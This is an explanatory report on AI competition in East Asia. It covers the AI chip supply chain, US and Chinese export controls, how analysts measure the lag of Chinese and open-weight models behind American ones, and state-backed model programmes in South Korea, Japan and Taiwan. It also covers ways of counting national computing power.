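# AI Competition and Supply-Chain Influence in East Asia

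## The four economies and how an AI chip is made

Mainland China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all want to build and use artificial intelligence, and each sells things the others need to do so. Chinese companies train some of the strongest openly published AI models. Taiwan is the leading producer of the processors that run such models. South Korean companies make the memory that sits beside those processors, and Japanese companies supply much of the silicon, chemicals and machinery used to make both. Here, "the four economies" means these four places and implies no position on Taiwan's contested status.

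Countries outside the four economies also play a large part. American companies design the leading AI processors and buy them in great numbers, the US government writes the trade rules that reach furthest beyond its own borders, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their security. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Many of the finished processors end up in Southeast Asia. In Haver Analytics' *Economic Letter from Asia* (2026), the economist Tian Yong highlights Malaysia, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced sizeable investments in data centres.

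### From a design to a printed wafer

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running a model. The best-known accelerators come from NVIDIA, a Californian company that owns no chip factories. It hires other companies for every stage of manufacturing, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names many of them. The report also lists NVIDIA's rivals in chip design: AMD and Intel; American cloud companies such as Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet; and the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu.

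An AI chip can have tens of billions of transistors, so engineers describe what a circuit should do, and design software turns the description into a layout and checks it for errors. The leading suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both in Silicon Valley, and Siemens EDA, an American-based arm of the German group Siemens. The software works from a kit of rules that the chosen factory supplies for its own process, so another company can't manufacture the same layout without long rework. A designer that loses access to its factory therefore faces delays even if another factory has spare capacity.

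The factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, 30 centimetres across for advanced chips. The main makers are Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, the Taiwanese chipmaker buys wafers from several sources to manage supply risk, and each supplier must first pass a strict quality certification. Because of this certification, a newcomer could not quickly replace a supplier that failed.

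The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, then projects a pattern onto it and washes part of it away to leave a stencil for the next step. The leading photoresist suppliers, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, are all Japanese. The factory also needs gases for etching and slurries for polishing, which come from a wider set of countries. Haver Analytics also lists gallium and germanium, two metals whose production China dominates, among the raw inputs of AI chips. This is slightly imprecise for gallium, which is used mostly in power, radio and optical components, so a shortage would hurt the equipment around the processor sooner than the processor itself.

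Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths let them print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines (Kazamuki Markets, *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain*, 2026), though Nikon and Canon of Japan still sell older types. ASML buys its optics from Zeiss in Germany and makes its light sources in San Diego, so part of each machine is made in the United States. Other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result, and these come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes the machines that coat the wafer with resist and develop it. A wafer goes through this cycle for dozens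 of layers and spends months in the factory.

### The foundry, the leading edge and yield

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The leading one is TSMC, in Hsinchu, Taiwan, which made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Samsung in South Korea runs a foundry alongside its memory business, and NVIDIA uses both companies' foundries. Intel in the United States and SMIC in Shanghai also take outside orders.

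"Leading-edge" describes the newest generation of manufacturing process that a factory can run in volume. Generations are named in nanometres, which once measured a part of the transistor but are now just labels. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in 2025, when its 3-nanometre process was in its fourth year. A 7-nanometre chip, leading-edge in 2018, is now three full generations behind. Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per calculation. An older process can still produce a usable AI accelerator, but a data centre needs more of these chips, and more power, to do the same work.

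Being able to make a chip is not the same as being able to make many of them. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work, and it falls steeply as chips get bigger, because one speck of dust or one misprinted line can ruin the whole of a chip. Engineers often start from a simple approximation:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, A the area of the chip in square centimetres and D the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.1, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90%. An accelerator of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has a yield of about 45%. A 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 64 such accelerators, so the factory gets about 29 good ones. If D rises to 0.5, the phone chip's yield drops to 61%, which is poor but still commercially viable. The accelerator's yield drops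 below 2%, or roughly one good chip per wafer.

Real factories get more usable chips than the formula predicts, because designers include spare blocks and sell slightly damaged chips with the bad parts switched off. Defects still ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones, so producing an advanced phone chip is weak evidence that a factory can supply accelerators in quantity. This also helps to explain why large accelerators tend to arrive on a process some time after phone chips do. For example, TSMC makes NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators on a refined version of its 5-nanometre process, although 3-nanometre production began in 2022.

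### Memory, packaging and the finished server

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a fast processor spends waiting for data. It is a stack of memory chips linked by thousands of vertical connections and placed within millimetres of the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM, and NVIDIA buys memory from all three.

The next step is packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. NVIDIA uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method, which places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of very dense wiring. That layer sits on a larger base that connects to the circuit board. Ibiden in Japan is a leading maker of such bases, and the insulating film inside them comes mostly from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States are the big independent packaging firms.

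Yield falls again during packaging, and these losses are more expensive because each failure can waste a good processor. If a package holds eight memory stacks and each has a 99% chance of surviving attachment, about 8% of packages fail. Packaging is also a separate limit on output, since a foundry with spare wafer capacity but no spare packaging lines cannot deliver more accelerators. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but processors made there still need memory and packaging before anyone can use them.

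The finished package goes to companies that test it, mount it on boards and build the boards into servers. For this work NVIDIA names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. Hon Hai also has plants in mainland China, Mexico and the United States. From this stage on, a firm can be based in one place and do the work in another, so who controls a step can depend on whether we go by the firm's nationality or its location.

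The last stage is the data centre, a building full of servers with the power and cooling to run them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the leading companies renting out this capacity, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead in China. Electricity is a large part of the cost and sometimes the limiting factor. China is well placed on electricity. Haver Analytics puts its demand in 2024 above 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than the United States, India, Russia and Japan combined. Since users can reach a data centre over the internet, a company in one country can train its model on chips that are located in a second country and owned by a firm from a third. An American rule of November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access to advanced chips, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

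### How an export control works

An export control forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. The authorities consider the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use, and a change in any of these can mean that a sale needs a licence. The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant shows good reason, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. The requirement alone can hurt the seller. When the US government told NVIDIA in April 2025 that its H20 chip, which complied with earlier limits, now needed a licence for China, demand fell and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion.

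Several governments use export controls. The Netherlands has required licences for advanced lithography machines since 1 September 2023, Japan controls chipmaking equipment, and China has restricted gallium, germanium and rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets, among other things). Kazamuki Markets points out that many of these measures are suspended rather than withdrawn. China's suspension of its wider rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States ends on 27 January.

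Unusually, US export rules can require a licence for a chip that never enters the United States. The rules ordinarily cover goods in the United States, American goods anywhere, and foreign goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25% for shipments to China. A processor made in Taiwan would usually fall below that threshold because it contains hardly any American parts. The foreign direct product rule can still cover it, depending on how it was made.

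The April 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives two main ways a foreign product can come under American jurisdiction. Either the product results directly from specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant with an essential piece of equipment that does. Testing equipment counts as essential. For advanced computing chips, the rule adds a condition about destination, such as the seller knowing that the shipment is bound for China.

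US export rules can apply when a Chinese company designs an accelerator in Shanghai and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The designers probably used Synopsys or Cadence software, and the foundry certainly uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. If the chip is powerful enough to be on the American control list, the foundry needs a licence from Washington to send it to Shanghai, even though a Chinese firm designed it and a Taiwanese firm made it in Taiwan. However, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stresses that many items within its jurisdiction need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

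Foreign foundries have reason to obey American rules because they need spare parts, servicing and new machines from American firms, and Washington can cut those off. In 2020 Washington applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and TSMC stopped shipping to it that September. In February 2022 this version still targeted only Huawei companies (Global Compliance News, 2022). Washington has since extended the rule to whole classes of product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added chipmaking equipment, in a package that also restricted HBM. A machine built abroad for an advanced Chinese chip factory can now come under American rules if it contains even one chip made with American tools.

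Most of today's restrictions build on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which began to take effect on 7 October of that year. The Bureau argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, including nuclear ones, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Earlier controls on American help with weapons programmes generally applied only to people who knew of the forbidden use, and the Bureau said this use had become very hard to detect because China mixed civilian and military research. The new rule therefore required a licence to send China high-performance chips, or computers containing them, whoever the buyer was, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It set similar terms for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but allowed case-by-case review for plants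 in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly places, which helped Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to support advanced chipmaking in China. New foreign direct product rules covered advanced computing and supercomputers, and another covered 28 Chinese organisations already on a US blacklist, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek and seven national supercomputing centres.

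### Having AI, supplying it and influencing others

People who ask who is ahead in AI often confuse three things. Having AI means that a country's developers can build capable models, its companies and public bodies use them, and all of them can get the computing power they need. Supplying AI means making something in the chain above, such as a photoresist or a finished server. Influence means getting another government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

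These can be held by different countries, as with the Taiwanese foundry's order from Shanghai, where the Chinese customer has the model to train, Taiwan has the factory, and Washington decides whether the order can be filled. Having a needed product doesn't guarantee the seller's government influence either, because a buyer that has an alternative or is willing to go without can refuse it. In February 2026 NVIDIA had an American licence to ship small numbers of its H200 accelerator to China, but did not know whether Beijing would let them in. Taiwan and South Korea make things that the whole industry would miss within months, but this doesn't show how good their own models are or whether a threat to stop shipments would change any decision in Beijing or Washington.

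## Measuring AI capability: best models, open models and everyday use

A country can be strong in AI because its developers have built one of the world's best models, because it has many developers who build good models, or because its people and companies use AI a great deal, whoever made it. China is far ahead of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on the first two measures. Rankings of everyday use differ widely by source, and one comparison puts China last of the four.

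### The best model and the number of strong developers

On Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, the best Chinese model is almost level with the best American one. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Researchers at Fudan University identified the American model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese one as ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

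The 2.7% figure is hard to interpret because in Arena's rating system, as in chess, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Top ratings were around 1,500 at the time, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted vote share would stay the same but the lead would shrink to 1.6%. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those older figures match the ones Stanford gave earlier for exam-style tests of knowledge and coding, so the comparison mixes two scales. Chinese models have certainly caught up a good deal since 2023, but the two figures don't measure how much.

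China also has several strong developers. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its May 2026 data, Moonshot's best model scored 151.6, Alibaba's 150.2 and Z.ai's 149.9. China's position would hardly change if one of these companies failed.

Stanford HAI counted 95 "notable", or more influential, AI models worldwide for 2025. The United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, leaving about ten for everywhere else, including Japan and Taiwan. Relative to population, South Korea produced more than China, with one notable model for every ten million people against one for every 47 million. However, the count gives a modest model the same weight as a world-leading one.

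### How researchers estimate the Chinese lag

Most researchers express the distance between American and Chinese models in time. They take the best Chinese model of a given day and ask how long ago the best American model was about as good. To answer this they need one score for models that took different tests, and the usual method comes from school examinations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses a simple version:

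p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. A model that solves hard tasks gets a high θ, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The gap grows daily until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, so a measurement from a single date can mislead.

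Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American models, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones closed. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind, up from the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. Epoch used a generous rule for deciding when an open model had caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

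CAISI (2026) estimated a longer lag, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. It placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 each solved 96% of one set of competition maths problems. On a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles from a partly private set, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

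CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its evaluation more credible. But it is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. It also gave five fields equal weight, so maths, where DeepSeek was nearly level, counted for only a fifth of the total. A buyer who mainly wanted a maths assistant could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's own account.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested only hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On the main network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was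 five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag there was probably longer than the headline range of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the newer figure did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

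The shorter estimates are probably too short. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies, which may serve a degraded version. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), warned in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many strong models to themselves. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's seven for this reason. This is a personal estimate, and the size of the correction depends on how long each company holds back a finished model.

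### One gap in months, points and rank

The highest score of any model on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag would put the best open model about 5 points behind, but Epoch measured a gap of 8 points. The generous rule for "caught up" explains most of the difference, because the stricter lag of six months would mean a gap of 7.5 points.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, shows how much the definition matters. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models are released at intervals and rarely have identical scores, so an analyst must match the weaker model to the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

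- The next one above was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which came out five months before Kimi.
- The next one below was GPT-5, at 150.0, which came out more than eight months before it.
- The best American model when Kimi came out was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. At 15 points a year, the 6.1 points between them are worth about five months.

The same scores therefore give a lag of anywhere from five months to more than eight. At least 14 American models scored higher than Kimi in Epoch's data, so it ranked 15th at best, although China ranked second among countries. Rank is a poor measure of the gap, because OpenAI alone had half a dozen versions scoring only a few points above Kimi.

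Percentages vary just as much. Kimi's 151.6 is 95% of the top score in Epoch's May 2026 data, which was 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own combined index, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51, which is 85% of the 60 it gave the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Using the same index, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a model only 3.4 months older.

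The practical effect of a gap also depends on the task. On CAISI's scale, each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easy task both would nearly always succeed, and a customer might choose the cheaper one. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared their costs.

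### Later readings and forecasts

Most estimates of how far open models lag are longer in autumn 2026 than in spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and one of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting security flaws.

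By late November the gap on Artificial Analysis's index was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The gap was 9 points in June, but Artificial Analysis revised its index in September, so some of the increase may come from the new scale. Epoch also changed the statistical model behind its index in November. Ahmed reports that the lag may reach nine months.

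There are two main reasons to expect a wider gap. Washington's rule of November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips could cut off computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has already told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, of how much distillation helps. Leading American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

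If this is right, losing distillation entirely would put Chinese developers more than a year behind, so a lag of nine months would mean they had lost only part of it. The evidence is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. Anthropic claims that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but expects them to find workarounds. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down, because Chinese capability is partly homegrown and partly derived from American work. This seems right, and it means two countries with the same score can have very different prospects.

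Chinese commentators disagree about how much the top score matters. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. It also quotes telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who agreed that the gap "could persist for quite some time" but thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes this as a different idea of leadership, in which the country that puts AI to use everywhere wins. It leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

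Strong test results also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two highest scorers on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Everyday use

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, estimated that more than 700 million people in China, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, up from its estimate of 515 million a year earlier. No other country has announced a larger number. The most popular Chinese chatbot, made by ByteDance, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, while OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than twice that many weekly users.

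Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) uses the same method across economies to estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. Its estimates are 30.7% for South Korea, 28.4% for Taiwan, 19.1% for Japan and 16.3% for mainland China, compared with 28.3% for the United States. Microsoft starts from data on the use of its own software and scales up to the whole population. This probably misses a lot of activity in China, where many people use chatbots through phone apps from Chinese companies.

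Surveys of everyday use give a different result from the other two methods. In its 2025 white paper, Japan's communications ministry reported an online survey in which 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI, compared with 81.2% of Chinese respondents. People who answer online surveys are more comfortable with technology than the average person, especially in a country where many older or rural people are rarely online.

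Estimates for China from around 2025 therefore range from 16% to 81%, and the official figure for June 2025 is about 37% of the population. Japan is behind South Korea and Taiwan in Microsoft's data and behind China in its own ministry's data, so there is stronger evidence for its low position than for China's. All of these surveys count anyone who used AI at all in a given period, so someone who used a chatbot once counts the same as an engineer who uses one all day. This makes the figures a poor measure of what AI does for a country's companies.

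### State-backed models in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

Governments in all three places want some sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power under domestic control. Stanford HAI found that the idea was a theme of many governments' AI policies in 2025.

South Korea runs its AI model programme as a knockout competition. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, led by the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the AI arm of the games company NC, LG's research lab, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. It helped them with processors, data and recruitment, and asked them to build models that perform at least 95% as well as the leading foreign ones. It planned to review the teams about every six months and narrow them to two in 2027.

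The first review, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmark results, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user judgement. LG came first in all three parts with K-EXAONE, which has 236 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion, and Upstage's Solar Open, with 102 billion, also advanced. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low. Naver scored high enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it for using foreign weights. In February, the ministry gave the vacant place to another start-up, Motif Technologies.

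How close a model comes to the 95% target depends on the index used. LG reported that K-EXAONE scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026, about 64% of the best closed models' score of about 50. The same model would look much closer to the target on Epoch's index, where even models from early 2023 score above 100. K-EXAONE still ranked among the ten best open-weight models in the world, a strong result for a country of South Korea's size.

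Japan spreads its support more widely. In February 2024 its economy ministry started GENIAC, a scheme that pays part of the computing costs of companies and universities that develop models. It accepted 10 projects in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third, with no elimination contest between teams. Some entrants, such as Preferred Networks with its 100-billion-parameter PLaMo, trained models from scratch, while others adapted foreign ones. The scheme has produced many specialised Japanese models, but none that competes with the best Chinese ones on general tests. Japan has also turned towards AI for machines. SoftBank and Sony are to lead a consortium, Noetra, that will develop a model for robotics, Robyn Klingler-Vidra of King's College London writes in Asia Times.

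Taiwan's programme is much smaller, and it builds on American models even though Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI processors. Its National Science and Technology Council began the project, called TAIDE, in 2023 with one public team and no competition. The team took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on text in the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwan uses. The version it published in April 2024 had 7 billion parameters, and later versions started from newer models by Meta and Google. The aim was a model suited to Taiwan's language and institutions that public bodies could run themselves.

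### A national model built on Chinese weights

Naver's case shows how hard it is to say what makes a model national. The company had trained its own language model, but for the part that turns images into numbers it used weights from Qwen 2.5-VL, an open-weight model by Alibaba. Naver argued that this part was standard and replaceable, and that the core of the system was its own. The ministry held that a team must train its model itself, starting from blank weights. Around the same time, a rival accused Upstage of copying a Z.ai model, citing similarities in a small group of parameters. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the rival apologised.

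The Japanese scheme has no such rule. ABEJA, one of its participants, built a Japanese model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Rakuten, a large online retailer, used support from the scheme for a model of about 700 billion parameters and presented it as the largest high-performance model in Japan. After Rakuten published the weights in March 2026, users noticed that the configuration file listed the design as DeepSeek-V3.

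Whether such a model is sovereign depends on what the government is worried about. If it fears that a foreign company could read sensitive data or switch off the service, Chinese open weights work well. As AISI notes, an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, send nothing back to the developer and keep using it as long as it likes, since nobody can recall the copies. In this respect, a Japanese ministry that runs an adapted Qwen model is more independent than one that rents a closed model from an American company.

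Further training can change a model's answers on political subjects, but new owners usually can't check what the model originally learned from, because developers rarely publish their training data. Starting from American or domestic weights doesn't fully solve the problem. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, withdrew a model that was based on Meta's Llama 2 and gave its nationality as Chinese. The researchers had used training data from mainland China.

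The main weakness of only adapting other people's models is that a country depends on someone continuing to publish good ones. Alibaba already keeps some of its stronger models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch lists as available only through the company's service. A country whose engineers have trained a large model from scratch would be in a better position if companies stopped releasing open weights. This is the best argument for the Korean rule, even though the Korean models are weaker than the free Chinese ones. The rule covers only the weights and leaves other dependencies in place, since the Korean teams mostly train on NVIDIA processors.

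Klingler-Vidra argues that East Asian governments are pursuing "sovereignty through, not in, AI" by making themselves necessary to others in one part of the AI supply chain. This fits Taiwan better than South Korea, which is funding both kinds of sovereignty.

### Taking a national ranking apart

Newspapers often report a single ranking of countries in AI, and one of the best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on each of several dozen indicators, including notable models, patents, investment and new laws, then combines the scores using weights that users can change. In the edition published in late 2025, which used data for 2024, the United States scored 78.6 and China 37.0. South Korea came fourth with 17.2 and Japan ninth with 16.0, so 1.2 points out of 100 separated countries five places apart.

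The effect of weights is easier to see in a smaller index, such as one that uses only notable models in 2025 and AI patents per head, with the leading country scoring 100 on each. On models, the United States scores 100, China 60 and South Korea 10. For patents, CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives 14.3 per 100,000 people in South Korea, 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States, which become scores of 100, 49 and 33. Each country's total then depends on how much each indicator counts.

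| Weight on models | Weight on patents per head | United States | China | South Korea | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 59.7 | 53.4 | 64.0 | South Korea, United States, China |
| 50% | 50% | 66.4 | 54.5 | 55.0 | United States, South Korea, China |
| 60% | 40% | 73.1 | 55.6 | 46.0 | United States, China, South Korea |

Raising the weight on models from 40% to 60% moves South Korea from first to last among the three countries. There is no correct weight, because the choice depends on the purpose. Models matter most for predicting where the next leading model will come from, while patents per head might matter more for studying how inventive a society is.

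The choice of indicator can matter even more than the weight. China has 97,990 patents in total, the United States 15,920 and South Korea about 7,400. If we use these totals instead of patents per head, with equal weights, China comes first with 80 points, followed by the United States with 58 and South Korea with 9. All of these figures count every patent equally, but Stanford HAI found that American patents have more impact than Chinese ones, so an index that accounted for quality would narrow China's lead or reverse it.

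## Measuring computing power: located, owned or rented

Researchers count a country's AI chips in three ways: the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, and the chips its companies use, including those they rent abroad. Location matters because a government can inspect or seize only the chips within its borders, ownership matters because the owner decides who may rent its chips, and use matters because a developer can train a model on any chips it can access. Epoch AI keeps a separate database for each count, though the one on use covers leading AI developers, not whole countries.

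Counts of computing power by location, owner and renter can differ widely, as a few sites show. Datasection, a Japanese company that moved into data centres from marketing software, bought 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a site near Osaka and 10,000 B300s for one in Sydney. *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, an article on the Russian news site ServerNews that cites the Financial Times, names China's Tencent as the only user in Osaka and the intended main user in Sydney. Datasection mentions only a "large customer". Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a plan for ByteDance to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that belong to Aolani Cloud. Japan also has ABCI 3.0, a public research supercomputer with 6,128 of Nvidia's older H200s.

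This example assumes that these four sites have all the AI computing power in the world and that the planned chips are installed. It counts Aolani as Malaysian, although its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. The table measures their computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and an H200 as 1.

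| Count | Japan | China | Malaysia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its soil | 18,600 | 0 | 90,000 | 25,000 |
| Owned by its companies | 43,600 | 0 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Used by its companies | 6,100 | 127,500 | 0 | 0 |

China goes from last place to first, and Japan from third to second. Tencent's share of the Osaka site alone has about twice the computing power of Japan's public machine. In the real world, the United States and China are far enough ahead to rank first and second on every measure, but the gap between them and the order of the countries below them change a great deal.

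### What TPP measures

To add different chips together, an analyst needs a common unit. US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. L is the length of the numbers in bits. The formula includes a 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The score covers every processing unit on the chip, and if the chip handles numbers of several lengths, the score is the highest result.

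According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from memory, which often determines how fast it can run a trained model. After Washington tightened its export rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. That is 15% of the H100's TPP. But the H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The American rule of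 January 2026, which allowed case-by-case sales of chips up to about the level of the H200, limits both TPP and memory bandwidth.

TPP also doesn't measure the links between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave fast processors waiting. Nvidia's H800, another chip for the Chinese market, had the same TPP as the H100 but slower links. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. The links are one reason to think it is right, since each added chip has to exchange data with the others.

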